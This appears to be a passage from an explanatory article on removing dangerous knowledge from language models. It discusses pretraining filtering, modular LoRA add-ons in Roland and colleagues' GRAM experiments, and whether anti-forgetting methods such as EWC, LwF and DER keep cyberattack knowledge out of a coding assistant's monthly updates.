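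None of this helps with a model that already exists. The company with the coding assistant would have to train a new one, or settle for distilling an unlearned version into fresh weights. No one can filter an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A reader of Roland and colleagues' post asked whether separation would still matter once models can keep learning and work out missing knowledge. One reply was that a model that must first read about virology needs more compute, and that a hosted model's developer can monitor what it reads. This is a reasonable answer for hosted models but gives little reassurance about open-weight ones.

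### What anti-forgetting methods then protect

Suppose the company trains a new assistant and keeps the knowledge of cyberattacks out. When monthly updates begin, the reference model lacks that knowledge. EWC ties the new model's weights to the reference model's weights, LwF keeps its outputs (or its hidden states, in Alssum and colleagues' version) close to the reference model's, and DER stores the reference model's logits. Because none of these methods would protect dangerous knowledge, the company can make them as strong as necessary to preserve the assistant's refusals. It also matters little whether the reference model dates from this month or last year, because no knowledge was removed in between.

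The LoRA models in the GRAM experiments come close to showing that one method can serve both aims. Roland and colleagues trained a base model only on general data and then froze it, the strictest possible protection against forgetting. They then trained an add-on for each dangerous subject while replaying general data. Deleting the add-on leaves exactly the frozen base, so freezing the base protects the old abilities and also makes the removal complete. Nobody seems to have tested EWC, LwF or DER on a filtered or modular model, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether later instruction or safety training would preserve the separation between modules.

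The monthly data could still teach the assistant what the original training left out, since new code may contain exploits. EWC would do little to prevent this, because it only weakly penalizes changes to weights that harmless tasks rarely use. LwF should resist more, because it compares the model's outputs with its reference's on the new code itself. The company would therefore have to filter or route every update as carefully as the original data. If some exploits got through and the company then used the updated assistant as its next reference, the anti-forgetting method would start to preserve knowledge of those exploits too.
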